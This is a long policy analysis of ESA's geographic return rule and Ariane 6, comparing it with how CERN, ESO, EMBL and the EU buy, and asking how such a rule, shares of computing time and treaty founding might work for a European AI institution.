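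In 2019 France's state auditor, the Cour des comptes, concluded that Europe had taken a cautious approach and that Ariane 6 "risks not being competitive over the long term", as Bloomberg's *Europe's Ariane 6 Rocket Is Doomed Even Before First Flight, Auditor Finds* reported. Dubois, in *French Watchdog Sees Challenges For Ariane 6*, adds that the auditor saw the rocket only as a transitional solution. The auditor objected mainly to the technology, because Ariane 6 loses its first stage on every flight, while SpaceX recovers and reuses the first stage of its rockets.

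According to de Selding's *French Defense Ministry*, the French defence ministry disputed the auditor's view of what a reusable rocket would be worth to Europe, but agreed that Europe's launch industry could not survive without far more state support. The ministry had a point about reuse, because if Europe launched ten rockets a year and flew each first stage ten times, its factories would build one first stage a year. By Draghi's figures, European governments account for only about 1% of world demand for launches. SpaceX gets more than 70% of its launches from its own satellites and the American government, so it can keep a reusable fleet busy.

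Geographic return may have made the choice harder. A country that earns its return by building new stages loses work when old ones are reused, so it has a reason to prefer a rocket that flies only once. But the low launch rate is enough to explain the decision. Draghi lists geographic return as one of three reasons Europe failed to react to reusable rockets. The other two are complicated decision-making and the fact that European governments don't have to buy European launches.

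The rule is also a doubtful explanation for the delay. When the first flight was 18 months behind schedule, IEDOM attributed this to the pandemic and technical difficulties. Two new American rockets, Vulcan and New Glenn, also first flew at least four years later than planned, although no treaty governed where their makers bought parts.

Ariane 6 has worked well since. Ars Technica's *Europe cancels planned upgrades for Ariane 6 rocket* (2026) reports that all eight of its missions in two years reached orbit, and that its start was much smoother than that of the two American rockets. Wohrer (2026), in *Ariane 6 et la Station spatiale internationale face aux recompositions géopolitiques*, calls its reliability almost perfect and the increase in its launch rate unprecedented. On one flight it carried 32 satellites for Amazon. Thousands of people across Europe contributed to the rocket, so a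 widely shared supply chain can evidently produce a reliable rocket if someone has the authority to assemble it.

The remaining problem is the price. The rocket has launched eight times in two years, a third of the planned rate, but its factories cost about as much to keep open as they would at the full rate. Ars Technica writes that high costs make the rocket's future uncertain. Europe cancelled planned upgrades in August 2026, nine months after ESA's members had agreed to provide less than half of the money ESA requested to adapt the rocket.

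It is hard to say how much of the high cost comes from geographic return. In 2014 the Cour des comptes reported that France's "intermediation" costs of paying for rocket work through ESA had grown strongly between 2003 and 2012, but these are the costs of using a middleman, and some would remain without national shares. The Belgian research institute GRIP (2026) argues that Ariane survives partly because the French military and its suppliers still control the programme. Abolishing geographic return would not remove their interest, and might strengthen it if smaller countries left.

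### Why treasuries want it

ESA inherited the rule from the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO), which built scientific satellites while ELDO tried and failed to build a rocket. *Reflections on Europe in Space* (Krige and Russo, 1994) describes how ESRO's contracts were out of proportion to countries' contributions in the mid-1960s, when France's return coefficient was about 2, Italy's about 0.75, and Spain's and Denmark's between 0.3 and 0.4.

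Spain threatened to leave in 1968 and Denmark in 1970. Also in 1968, Italy refused to pay for a pair of satellites because their costs were rising and its companies had little part in them. Its refusal set the precedent for ESA's optional programmes. These governments had joined a scientific organisation, and the science was going well, yet they were prepared to leave over contracts. Their behaviour is stronger evidence of how much geographic return matters to governments than any later statement by a minister in its favour.

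ESRO responded by encouraging companies to bid in international teams that gave demanding work to firms from neglected countries. If two bids were roughly equal, the team that did more to correct the national balance won. ESRO launched its first three satellites successfully in 1968. Like ELDO, it divided work among countries, and it had staff who could supervise the result. The comparison is imperfect because a satellite is easier to build than a heavy rocket, but the two organizations had many of the same members in the same decade.

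Small countries had a particular reason to insist on geographic return. When ESRO's members reorganised its budget in 1971, France wanted to leave the development of space technology to national programmes. Sweden protested that a country without a large programme of its own could acquire the skills it needed only through common research. Under open competition, companies from such a country would have lacked the experience to win contracts, and could have gained it only by winning them.

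Even Draghi acknowledges that for decades the rule enabled governments to commit significant national budgets to common programmes and helped their industries enter new fields. The Cour des comptes' *Rapport public annuel 2019* (2019) likewise credits it with bringing other countries and their companies into Ariane. The record pledges of 2025 fit this account but are weak evidence on their own, because war in Europe and doubts about American help would have increased spending on space under almost any rule.

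According to ESPI's *Space for Prosperity, Peace and Future Generations* (2023), European governments have gradually come to judge space spending by its direct economic and industrial return, and have tended to forget aims such as autonomy. They spend about 0.07% of national income on space, compared with 0.25% in the United States. Even if geographic return persuades governments to contribute, their spending is still low by American standards.

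### What would have happened without it?

There is no reliable estimate of geographic return's net effect on cost. Draghi combined industry statistics with an argument about causes. Sales by the European space industry fell from €8.6 billion in 2021 to €8.3 billion in 2022, with the heaviest losses in rockets and satellite applications. But Europe applied much the same rule when Ariane dominated the commercial launch market, so the rule alone cannot explain why the industry fell behind. The arrival of SpaceX explains more, although the rule may have slowed Europe's response.

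*Critical Spaces* (2022), a journal article that compares the history of American and European space institutions, finds that their founding rules have shaped them deeply but that the distribution of power in the world has mattered more. Because it compares whole institutions, it cannot isolate the effect of a single purchasing rule such as geographic return. Krige and Russo's archival work shows how governments reacted to poor returns, but archives do not record the prices ESRO would have paid in an open competition.

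ESA also buys satellites with EU money, to which geographic return does not apply. In principle, a researcher could test the rule's effect on prices directly by comparing what ESA pays for similar parts under the two systems. The researcher would need access to confidential bids and would have to allow for differences between missions. The comparison would also miss some of the effect, because the same companies bid under both systems, using factories that geographic return helped to create.

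Without such a study, a simple calculation at least shows what is at stake. Let *m* be the extra cost that the rule causes, and *d* the share of its funding that ESA would lose without the rule. ESA can buy more with the rule than without it if

*m* < *d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

If governments would contribute a fifth less without geographic return, the rule is worth having as long as it raises costs by less than 25%. If they would contribute only a twentieth less, the limit is about 5%. For example, if the rule raised prices by 10%, the €22.3 billion that governments pledged to ESA in 2025 would buy work worth €20.3 billion. If ESA had dropped the rule and lost a fifth of the pledges, it would have had €17.8 billion to spend.

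The calculation leaves out delay, which in a fast market can do more harm than a high price. It also treats money that leaves ESA as lost, although governments would probably spend some of it at home, where the return is close to 100% and competition is usually weaker. For a finance minister whose companies win few ESA contracts, the obvious alternative to geographic return is the national space agency, whereas critics tend to compare it with a single open European market.

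CNES first designed the Ariane rocket in 1972 as a purely French project, and France offered it to other European countries on condition that they paid at least 40% of the cost. Without a promise of work for their companies, those countries would have had little reason to accept. France might then have built the rocket alone, perhaps faster and with fewer suppliers, but its taxpayers would have had to pay the full cost. Belgium and Spain would probably not have gained a rocket industry.

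### How other organisations buy

CERN, ESO and EMBL also spend their members' money, and none of them has a rule as strict as ESA's.

| Organisation | How it chooses suppliers | What it does for members with few contracts |
|---|---|---|
| ESA | Competition, within limits that depend on national shares | Return targets, subcontracting requirements and, in the last resort, direct awards |
| CERN | For equipment, normally the lowest bid that meets the specification | Lets some of their bidders match the lowest price |
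| ESO | Competitive tenders, mainly in member states | No fixed return |
| EMBL | Competitive purchasing | No fixed return |
| EU space programme | Open competition under EU rules | No fixed return |

CERN calculates return coefficients much as ESA does, and classes members as well balanced or poorly balanced. Suppose a company in a well-balanced country offers magnets for CHF 1 million, and a company in a poorly balanced one asks for CHF 1.15 million. Because the second offer is within 20% of the first, CERN can give that company the contract if it matches the lower price. CERN pays the same either way, so the preference costs it almost nothing at the time. Over time, though, companies in well-balanced countries may stop preparing careful bids if they expect to lose after making the best offer.

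Price matching can help a country whose companies are nearly competitive, but not one where no company can make magnets. ESA's weighting factors and subcontracting requirements are supposed to close gaps in capability like this one.

ESO accepts large imbalances between what members contribute and the contracts their companies win. In 2016 it gave an Italian consortium a contract worth about €400 million for the dome and main structure of the Extremely Large Telescope. That is more than a quarter of the telescope's current budget and far above Italy's share of contributions. ESO's members tolerate this because they joined for the telescopes, and because their institutes can earn observing time by building instruments. At EMBL, two-thirds of spending goes to staff, so members have much less contract money to argue about, and they look for their return in trained people.

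The EU's space programme is the closest comparison with ESA, since ESA often does the buying for it. In 2022 the EU entrusted ESA with €2 billion, which ESA spent under EU rules on open competition. The results are good. Draghi describes Galileo as the most accurate satellite navigation system and Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme, as the most comprehensive source of such data in the world. But the EU had hoped to have Galileo working by 2008, and its first services began in December 2016. ESA's members had paid for part of the early development and quarrelled over their companies' roles, so both ESA's system and the EU's contributed to the delay.

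The EU can do without geographic return because its members cannot opt out of individual programmes. They agree on a seven-year budget, and a country whose companies win nothing from Galileo still has to pay its share. It may receive more than its share of farm subsidies or regional funds instead. ESA has no other policies to compensate a disappointed member with, and most of its budget depends on subscriptions that governments can reduce every three years. Draghi wants ESA to award work through industrial competition. ESA could do this more safely if more of its members' contributions were mandatory.

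### More competition inside ESA

Since 2023 ESA has tried to introduce competition without giving up its members' contributions. One way is to buy services and let companies choose the design and suppliers, as with its planned cargo service to the International Space Station. In May 2024 ESA chose Thales Alenia Space and a start-up called The Exploration Company for the first phase and gave each €25 million. This kept two designs in competition for relatively little money, but neither company has yet had to prove that it can deliver cargo at a good price.

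The Flight Ticket Initiative, which ESA and the European Commission presented in 2023, applies the same idea to launches. The two bodies promised to be early customers for five launch companies, four of them newcomers, between 2024 and 2026. Draghi welcomed the competition but warned that the scheme could divide national programmes and companies further. He expected only about 10% of the world's launches between 2023 and 2032 to be open to European providers.

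The European Launcher Challenge has shown that his worry was justified. ESA did not tell the five preselected companies to spread their work across Europe, which should reduce the number of awkward interfaces between parts of each rocket. But governments mostly funded companies in their own countries. Each rocket may have a simpler supply chain than Ariane 6, but Europe is paying for several rockets of a similar size.

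This may still be a sensible way to begin. Private investors share the cost, and if one company fails the others can continue, as they did when one of the five went out of business. Europe may learn more from several weak designs in competition than from one protected design. The duplication becomes expensive if governments use launch orders to keep all the remaining companies in business after other customers have shown which rockets they want.

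The programme's results to 2026 are mostly financial. Some companies have contracts, and some pledges still had no recipient in March. The competition will not have changed ESA's habits until a government agrees to launch its satellite on another country's rocket because it is cheaper.

### When the rule helps and when it harms

Geographic return works best when engineers can divide a product into parts whose boundaries will not change, as they can with a scientific satellite. One country can build the antenna and another the power supply, the prime contractor can fix the connections early, and no competitor will be selling a cheaper version of the same mission a year later. The rule also suits a new field in which several countries want to acquire skills, because the extra cost then pays for those skills.

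Geographic return does more harm when the design has to change quickly, because each change can take work away from a government that has already paid for it. ELDO's members could not drop a rocket stage even when their own experts advised it. It also does more harm when production runs are short and customers can buy elsewhere, as with launches. ESA can pass a higher price on to governments for a mission to Jupiter, but a satellite operator facing a higher launch price will go to SpaceX.

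The evidence for the rule's political benefit is stronger than the evidence for its harms. Governments have shown repeatedly that they will reduce or withhold money when their companies get too little work, so the benefit is fairly certain, at least for members that could spend the money at home. The rule very likely raises prices, but the increase has not been measured. Its effect on speed is even harder to establish, because ordinary engineering trouble also causes delays. This favours loosening the rule first for commercial products, where delays and high prices drive customers away, and keeping it where governments would otherwise mainly spend the money separately. In either case, a single body needs the power to reject a bad part, whichever country made it.

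## Geographic return applied to an AI budget

An AI institution would spend much of its money outside its member states, so a rule like ESA's could distribute only the rest among them. ESA can promise its members contracts because European companies can build satellites and rockets. No European company sells chips that can replace those of Nvidia and AMD for training large models. Both are American companies that rely on factories in Taiwan.

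### What an AI project buys

The largest payment for LUMI-AI, a supercomputer due to open in Kajaani, Finland, in 2027, goes to a supplier outside the six countries that help fund it. EuroHPC pays half of the cost, and Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland pay the rest. *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026), an announcement by Sigma2, which operates Norway's national supercomputers, gives the total budget as over €612 million. The hardware contract accounts for €387.8 million of this, or 63%, and went to the French company Bull, which will build the machine with AMD's chips. AMD's share is unclear because the price in EuroHPC JU (2026) also covers delivery, installation and maintenance, and the chips are not listed separately.

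Juijn and colleagues' plan for a CERN for AI gives a more detailed breakdown, but it uses 2024 prices. The last two columns of the table are rough judgements about the European market.

| Purchase | Share of the plan | Likely suppliers | Could members share the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 41% | Nvidia | No |
| Connections between chips | 16% | Mostly American companies | A little |
| Buildings, cooling, power equipment | 21% | Local builders, European equipment makers | The equipment, but not the building work |
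| Staff | 14% | None, since the institution pays them directly | Only through hiring |
| Energy and other operations | 8% | Companies near the site | Hardly |

Between 41% and 57% of the money would therefore leave Europe. Some of it would return indirectly, because the Taiwanese factories buy their most advanced machines from the Dutch company ASML, but a return coefficient would not include this. The plan has no separate item for data, which would be the easiest purchase to spread among the members, because each has publishers, broadcasters and archives that could license text or recordings in its own language.

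### A budget of €1,000 million

Suppose an AI institution has €1,000 million to spend. It buys foreign chips for €600 million, pays its staff €150 million and gives contracts worth €250 million to companies in its member states. Companies in the host state win €150 million of these contracts, because the data centre is there, and companies in the other member states win the remaining €100 million. The host state pays 20% of the budget.

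ESA's formula divides a member's share of contracts by its share of contributions. The host pays 20% of contributions and receives 60% of the contracts, so its coefficient is 3. The other members pay 80% and receive 40%, so their average is 0.5. To raise that average to 0.8, the lowest minimum that ESA's convention allows, the institution would have to move €60 million of work from the host to the other members. These results depend heavily on what the institution counts.

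| What counts | Host | Other members (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with members' companies | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| The same, after €60 million of work moves | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| Contracts and foreign purchases | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Contracts and salaries, with all salaries credited to the host | 3.75 | 0.31 |
| Contracts and salaries, with salaries credited to employees' home countries | 2.25 | 0.69 |
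| Contracts, with most of the host's work weighted at a quarter | 1.88 | 0.78 |

If foreign purchases count, even the host appears to have too little work. No transfer can bring the others to 0.8, because they would need €544 million in contracts, more than twice what all the members' companies receive. Staff spend most of their pay where they live, which favours the host. But the imbalance shrinks if the institution hires from each country in proportion to its contribution and credits the salaries to those countries.

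The last row uses ESA's weighting factors, which discount work of little technological interest. It assumes that €120 million of the host's contracts are for construction and electricity and count at a quarter of their value. The others then come within a few million euros of the minimum without any transfer of work. Weighting would therefore be the cheapest way for an AI institution to satisfy such a rule, although some finance ministers would see it as an accounting trick.

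They would have a point, because the coefficients don't show how little money comes back. The other members receive 12.5 cents in contracts for every euro they pay before the transfer and 20 cents after it, even though their coefficient of 0.8 then looks respectable. ESA's members seem to get back 90 cents or more. A government that joined an AI institution to win contracts would be disappointed under any version of the rule.

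The institution could also keep the contracts as they are and charge the host more, much as ESA's Fair Contribution experiment adjusts payments to the work. But the host's payment would have to rise from €200 million to €500 million before the others reached a return of 0.8. Few governments would agree to pay €300 million more to avoid losing €60 million of work.

Moving the work would not necessarily cost much. If the new suppliers charged 20% more, the institution would pay an extra €12 million, or 1.2% of its budget. Delay could cost more. Chips worth €600 million lose €10 million of their value every month if they last five years, and almost €17 million if they last three. If the chips had already arrived, a month's wait for a new supplier's cooling equipment could cost as much as the higher prices.

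### How governments might spread the work

Much of the host's €150 million would pay for things tied to the site, such as concrete, cables and a grid connection. The institution could buy pumps, transformers and software elsewhere. If those purchases did not bring members enough contracts, they might demand a second data centre.

Splitting a data centre between countries does less harm than splitting a rocket. ELDO's Europa needed all its stages to work on the same day, but a data centre in Spain can keep running when one in Poland fails. The extra staff are also affordable. Keeping five people on duty at a site at all times takes about 25 employees, who would cost about €3 million a year at EMBL's average cost per person.

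Members lose the ability to run the largest jobs at one site. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), the rules for the EU's planned AI gigafactories, put the capacity of JUPITER, the most powerful existing EuroHPC machine for AI, at the equivalent of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If governments divided a gigafactory equivalent to 100,000 H100s among four countries, each would have a machine about the size of JUPITER. Most academic users would hardly notice, but developers of a frontier model would have to train it across the sites.

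The tender allows a gigafactory to have several sites but tries to prevent them from becoming separate projects. The sites must share one management and business model and work as a single technical system. At least one site must be large enough to qualify as a gigafactory by itself, and a project that crosses borders may have only one site per country. These rules would be a sensible minimum for an AI treaty too.

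Governments could not assign parts of a language model to different countries as they can the stages of a rocket, because training adjusts all the model's parameters together. Two countries cannot each train half of the layers and join them at the end. Researchers have merged models trained separately on different subjects, but they usually started with copies of the same model, which somebody had to train first.

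The work before and after the main training run is much easier to divide. One country can prepare Finnish medical texts while another writes tests for dangerous behaviour, and both can deliver their work as files in an agreed format. If the tests are poor, the institution can replace them without rebuilding the model. This kind of division works for scientific satellites, and it can work for an AI model as long as one team decides what goes into it.

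Protected suppliers would do the most damage inside the training cluster. Suppose a tenth of the chips came from a favoured European company and ran at half speed. If every chip received the same amount of work, the rest would wait for the slow ones, and training would take twice as long. Giving the slow chips half as much work would cut the loss to 5% of capacity, but engineers would have to maintain software for two kinds of chip. The European chips would do less harm answering users' questions after training, since each answer needs only a few chips. An institution that wanted to support a new chip company could start by using its chips for that work.

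Recent European supercomputer contracts have not consistently gone to companies from the countries paying for the machines. The French company Bull won the LUMI-AI contract, but France is not among the six countries buying LUMI-AI, although its taxpayers contribute to EuroHPC's half through the EU budget. The Next Web's *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* reports that the French state bought Bull outright in March 2026, about five months before that contract. EuroHPC JU (2026) announced in April that Bull had also won the contract for a Swedish machine. In Luxembourg, the Italian company E4 won an €80 million contract, with the American company Dell as subcontractor, according to EuroHPC JU (2026).

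A strict return rule would have forced the six countries to look for a builder at home, and none of them has one of Bull's size. Without such a rule, they could choose among the few companies able to do the work. But there are so few European suppliers that they can face little competition even without a treaty protecting them. If buyers also insist on European ownership for security reasons, Bull will have little reason to lower its prices.

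### Hours instead of contracts

EuroHPC and the six countries that fund LUMI-AI divide its computing time in line with their investments, which they can do much more exactly with time than with contracts. Norway pays €20.4 million, or 3.3% of the €612 million, and Sigma2 puts Norway's share of the machine at just over 3%. Norway's coefficient for the main supply contract is zero, but its share of the machine will give it more computing power than Olivia, currently its most powerful supercomputer. Sigma2, which arranged the purchase, naturally presents it as a success, but Norway could hardly have bought the same capacity at home for so little.

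Czechia is making a smaller contribution of €7.37 million, according to IT4Innovations' *Czech Republic Gains Access to One of Europe's Most Powerful Supercomputers* (2026), which would be about 1.2% of the same total. Researchers in all six countries can also compete for time from EuroHPC's half, which is open to users across Europe. The guaranteed national shares have the same advantages and drawbacks as ALMA's.

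In the €1,000 million example, €600 million would buy about 18,000 chips at Juijn and colleagues' price. If the chips were in use 80% of the time, they would provide about 130 million GPU-hours a year. A member that paid 10%, or €100 million, would receive 13 million of these hours a year, enough for 32 projects of 400,000 GPU-hours each. A 2025 proposal implies a price of about €1.30 per hour, which would make the member's share worth €17 million a year. Over five years that comes to €84 million, or less if prices keep falling. A member outside the host state could expect about €12.5 million in contracts for the same payment.

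Computing time also avoids the difficulty with foreign suppliers, because a GPU-hour is just as useful to a Norwegian hospital if the chip comes from California. Its main disadvantage is that a country with few AI researchers might leave much of its share idle, and unused hours cannot be stored. The institution could let members lend or sell their hours to each other, or return them to the open call in exchange for more hours later.

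LUMI-AI's members also get help with this. LUMI AI Factory's *Accelerating European AI innovation for research and development activities* (2026) lists 13 initial services, including training and advice, which are free for start-ups, smaller companies, researchers and public bodies. The AI Factory has offices in Helsinki, Espoo and the Czech city of Ostrava. For a country that pays a little over 1%, a local office that teaches companies to use the machine may be worth more than a subcontract for cables.

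### The competition for gigafactories

The EU's gigafactory programme handles national interests differently, by asking each government to pay for a site in its own country. In July, EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) invited companies and public bodies to bid for up to seven sites, which it expects to be in at least seven countries. Smaller gigafactories need the equivalent of 75,000 H100 chips and larger ones at least 100,000. Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (2026) reports that about €10 billion should come from public budgets and €20 billion from private investors, and that the chips will still be American.

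A draft funding model that EuroHPC JU circulated in 2025 offered grants of up to 35% of the cost of the computing equipment. The final tender replaced these with advance orders for computing time. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU's orders cannot exceed 17% of the equipment cost and that governments must at least match them. The combined orders can therefore reach about the same level as the grants, but the companies have to finance construction first. This shifts some of the risk that a site opens late or never from governments to the companies.

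In guidance published before the call, EuroHPC JU said that a government supports only the site on its own territory. A government owes nothing if no project there wins, and it may buy time from a gigafactory elsewhere. Governments have no role in choosing the winners. Under the guidance, the EU and the host would receive computing time over five years. No one needs to calculate a return coefficient, because a government's money goes to another country's site only if that government chooses to buy time there.

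Agence Europe reports that France promised €100 million in orders for a project "on French soil". Portugal wants a gigafactory at Sines. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) puts the public money for computing time there at up to €200 million, which EuroHPC would match. *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026) reports that Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain also back plans for the largest sites. Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call to spur over EUR 30 billion* reports that up to four of the seven projects fall into the first of two categories, where each can receive at most €100 million from the EU in the first phase. That leaves three places in the other category. If that category is for the largest sites, at least two of the five countries will miss out, unless some share a project.

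This approach should produce seven hosts sooner than a treaty could, but it may not produce the best seven sites. A project with cheap electricity cannot win if its government has pledged no money, and no other government has a reason to pay for it. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), bidding in the second category closed on 3 December, but EuroHPC extended the first category's deadline to February 2027 so that governments could complete their budget procedures.

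Public orders are also small compared with the investment. The Commission expects each gigafactory to cost at least €4–5 billion, so if the EU matched Portugal's €200 million, the two would cover at most a tenth. The operators must find other customers for the rest. Open Future notes that the tender lets them start with global cloud companies, whose services need not meet all of the tender's conditions on European control. A government can secure its own computing hours this way, but it may also help build a data centre that mostly serves the American companies it wanted to depend on less.

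### Models, people and shares

The institution could also give members access to its models, which would cost little beyond the chips that run them. It could limit free access to members, sell licences to everyone else and divide the income among members in proportion to their contributions. Members would earn money only if customers preferred the institution's models to competing ones, which is far less certain than receiving a share of the computing time.

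Trained staff would be a valuable but small return. At Juijn and colleagues' €500,000 per person, the example's €150 million for salaries would pay for 300 people. If 20% of them left each year, as at EMBL, a country that paid 5% of the budget could expect to receive about three a year. Short courses like EMBL's would reach many more people.

Shares in a company would give members a claim on future profits and protect them if a foreign company bought what they had helped to build. In 2024, AMD agreed to buy Silo AI, a Finnish company that had used publicly funded supercomputers, for $665 million. If the public bodies had received a 5% stake in return for the computing time, they would have earned about $33 million. Most start-ups are never worth that much, so governments would need stakes in many to have a reasonable chance of a profit. Ownership would also give governments a financial interest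 in releasing a model quickly, which could put pressure on the evaluators who test whether it is safe.

### What the proposals offer members

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), the source of the Silo AI case and the GPU-hour price, proposes a public AI company for countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain. At Airbus, Britain made the wings, Germany the fuselage and Spain the tail, while France assembled the aircraft. In the AI company, members would specialise in training, testing, adapting or running models according to what each does best, and their roles could change over time. The paper rejects permanent national quotas and suggests starting with four laboratories instead of twenty.

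Each country would also have its own organisation to adapt the common models to its language and run them in local data centres. This would suit the technology and give every member some work without dividing the main training run. These organisations could receive public data and computing time on favourable terms, and governments could take shares in them.

The plan is weaker on how to divide the work among countries. If each country does what it is already good at, France may train the models for years while smaller members only translate and install them. In 1971, Sweden raised a similar objection to France's plans for space technology. Tan and colleagues also concede that governments could influence demand for aircraft more easily than demand for AI, because many buyers were national airlines.

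*Towards a European Large-Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, 2024), a paper for the think tank CEPS, calls for a much larger programme of €100–120 billion over seven years. It favours distributed governance, with research and testing in many places under central coordination, and mentions EMBL as an example of how member states could supply part of the money. The paper lists benefits for Europe as a whole, such as higher productivity and less dependence on other powers, but offers no rule for dividing contracts, computing time or income among the countries that pay.

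An international AI programme would need a geographic return rule. By Renda's own account, European AI research and venture capital are concentrated in London, Munich, Paris and Eindhoven, so an open competition would probably send much of the work to those cities. A country asked for 2% of the cost would owe roughly €300 million a year, and its parliament would want to know what the country would get for it. A guaranteed 2% of the computing time would be a clearer answer than a promise of contracts for companies the country may not have.

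## Founding an AI body by treaty or under EU law

Countries can share computing time only after some organisation has the legal power to buy chips, hire staff and sign contracts. CERN, ESO, EMBL and ESA received that power from treaties, which entered into force between 5 and 21 years after each was first proposed. EU law offers quicker ways to found a joint body, and on 2 December 2026 seven governments announced that they would use one for an AI laboratory.

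### How long the four treaties took

Governments set up a treaty organisation by signing a convention, which each country then ratifies, usually after a vote in parliament. The convention enters into force once enough countries have ratified it.

| | First proposal | Signature | Entry into force | First major result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | December 1949, by the physicist Louis de Broglie | July 1953 | September 1954 | 1958: a rare decay of the pion, a short-lived particle |
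| ESO | 1953, by the astronomers Walter Baade and Jan Oort | October 1962 | January 1964 | 1976: first light of a 3.6-metre telescope |
| EMBL | 1962, by the physicist Leo Szilard and colleagues | May 1973 | July 1974 | 1980: genes that shape the fruit-fly embryo, work that later won a Nobel Prize |
| ESA | 1959, by Edoardo Amaldi | May 1975 | October 1980 | December 1979: first flight of Ariane |

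The 21-year figure for ESA overstates the delay, because Amaldi's call first led to ESRO and ELDO, whose conventions entered into force in early 1964. What counts as a first result is also debatable. ESO had a small telescope in Chile by 1966, but its founders had wanted a large one.

Ratification took 14 or 15 months at CERN, ESO and EMBL. At ESA it took more than five years because the convention required ratification by all ten founding states, and France ratified last. The other three conventions took longer to reach signature than to ratify: three and a half years at CERN, about nine at ESO and more than ten at EMBL.

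CERN was founded quickly, partly because its supporters knew which machine they needed and because UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, could call governments together. Even so, Niels Bohr and some British physicists wanted to build on existing laboratories rather than start with a giant accelerator. ESO lost its British partners during the planning, and France hesitated for years while it was short of money. In 1959 the Ford Foundation, an American charity, offered the project $1 million on condition that at least four of the five remaining countries signed.

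The case for EMBL was hard to make to governments because molecular biologists could do excellent work in ordinary university laboratories. The founders of ELLIS met similar doubts about AI and never got their treaty. ESA needed a bargain between its largest funders. Under the 1973 deal, France got its rocket, West Germany got Spacelab (a laboratory that flew in the American Space Shuttle), and Britain got a communications satellite for ships.

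A body under EU law does not need a new treaty, so its founders can skip ratification. Judging by these precedents, that would save a little over a year. The founders would still have to agree on a purpose, a site and how to divide the costs, which took ESO and EMBL most of a decade.

### Working before ratification

All four organisations started work before their conventions entered into force. In February 1952, eleven governments signed a short agreement that set up a provisional council for CERN. The council paid for four study groups, two on accelerators, one on the laboratory and one on theory, and chose Geneva as the site that October. Builders broke ground in May 1954, four months before the convention entered into force.

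The provisional council could also change its plans quickly. In August 1952 a few of its engineers visited Brookhaven, an American laboratory, and learned of a new way to focus a beam of particles. By October the council had replaced its original design with one for a machine with more than twice the energy. It had spent little money and promised no contracts, so nobody lost much by the change.

ESA operated through an older organisation, ESRO, until its own convention came into force. From the day after the convention was signed in 1975, the members ran ESA by the new rules as far as possible, while ESRO remained the legal employer and contract partner. ESA flew its first Ariane ten months before the convention took effect. EMBL's supporters could rely on the European Molecular Biology Conference, which paid for courses and fellowships while governments discussed the laboratory.

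ESO, by contrast, had a convention in force from 1964 but too few engineers to build its large telescope. In 1970 it made an agreement with CERN, moved the project to Geneva and drew on CERN's technical staff. The telescope was ready in 1976. The date of an organisation's legal founding is therefore a poor guide to when it can do its job.

The founders of an AI institution could start in the same way. A provisional council could rent chips, choose a site and recruit the first researchers under contracts with an existing body such as EMBL or a national laboratory. The council probably could not order €13 billion worth of chips, the largest item in Juijn and colleagues' plan, because a supplier or lender would want to know who pays if a parliament votes no. Senior researchers might also hesitate to leave secure jobs for an employer that does not yet exist.

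### How fast each body can change course

Once an organisation exists, its speed depends on how long its budget lasts and how many members must agree to change it.

| | How long the money lasts | What a change needs |
|---|---|---|
| CERN | One year, within a five-year plan that the Council updates annually | A simple majority for most decisions |
| EMBL | One year, within a five-year programme | A qualified majority for the budget; unanimity for the basic elements of the programme |
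| ESO | One year, with separate approval for large telescopes | A council decision; unanimity to admit a member |
| ESA | Five years for science, with a new sum after three; about three years between ministerial meetings | Unanimity on science funding; two-thirds of the participants for an optional programme's annual budget |
| Joint undertaking | Up to seven years, in line with the EU's budget | The governing board for yearly plans; EU governments for a new mandate |

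How fast an organisation moves depends only partly on these rules. In 2025, ministers funded ESA's new security programme five months after the council permitted it, because a ministerial meeting happened to be due. If the council had given permission in January 2026, the programme might have waited almost three years for funding.

AI changes faster than any of these budget periods allow for. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software.

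At that rate, tasks become about ten times longer in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). Their length would double four times while a treaty was ratified at CERN's pace, and ten times between two of ESA's ministerial meetings, making them about a thousand times longer. A research plan that ministers approve at one meeting will very probably be out of date by the next, although the trend may not last through ten doublings.

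Governments could still fix an AI institution's total budget for several years, as long as they did not also fix its research agenda. EMBL's Director General can move whole groups into new subjects as contracts expire. The director of an AI institution would need to move chips and staff between projects within weeks, without asking the council. This freedom is harder to grant under ESA's system, where Italy could assign every euro of its exploration money to particular work. An AI council would also need a quick way to add money, since the cost of building a competitive model can rise well before the next budget is set.

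### The case for a treaty

Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of the research confederation CAIRNE, want a coalition of EU members and like-minded countries to found an AI centre by treaty. They argue that a treaty gives an organisation political legitimacy and funding that outlasts any one government, and keeps it free from direct control by companies, single countries or the European Commission.

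The histories of the four organisations largely support the claim that treaties make funding stable. All four have outlasted dozens of governments, and a member state that wants to leave must do so openly and with notice. CERN's members also had to stay for at least seven years. However, Spain left CERN in 1969, largely because of the cost, and rejoined in 1983. Italy, Spain and Denmark also threatened ESRO's budget despite its treaty.

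Stability can also keep a budget flat, as it did for ESA's science programme. Astronomers can plan a telescope on a flat budget, but a frontier AI programme would need a growing one, and CERN offers no example of members multiplying their contributions within a few years.

The record on independence is more mixed. CERN's members have protected it from any single government, but they control it together, as they showed by excluding Russia. Hoos and Irgens argue that accepting only public funding also protects CERN's decisions from private interests. EMBL weakens this part of their case, because it takes money from private foundations and has kept control of its research. The conditions attached to a gift seem to matter more than whether the giver is public.

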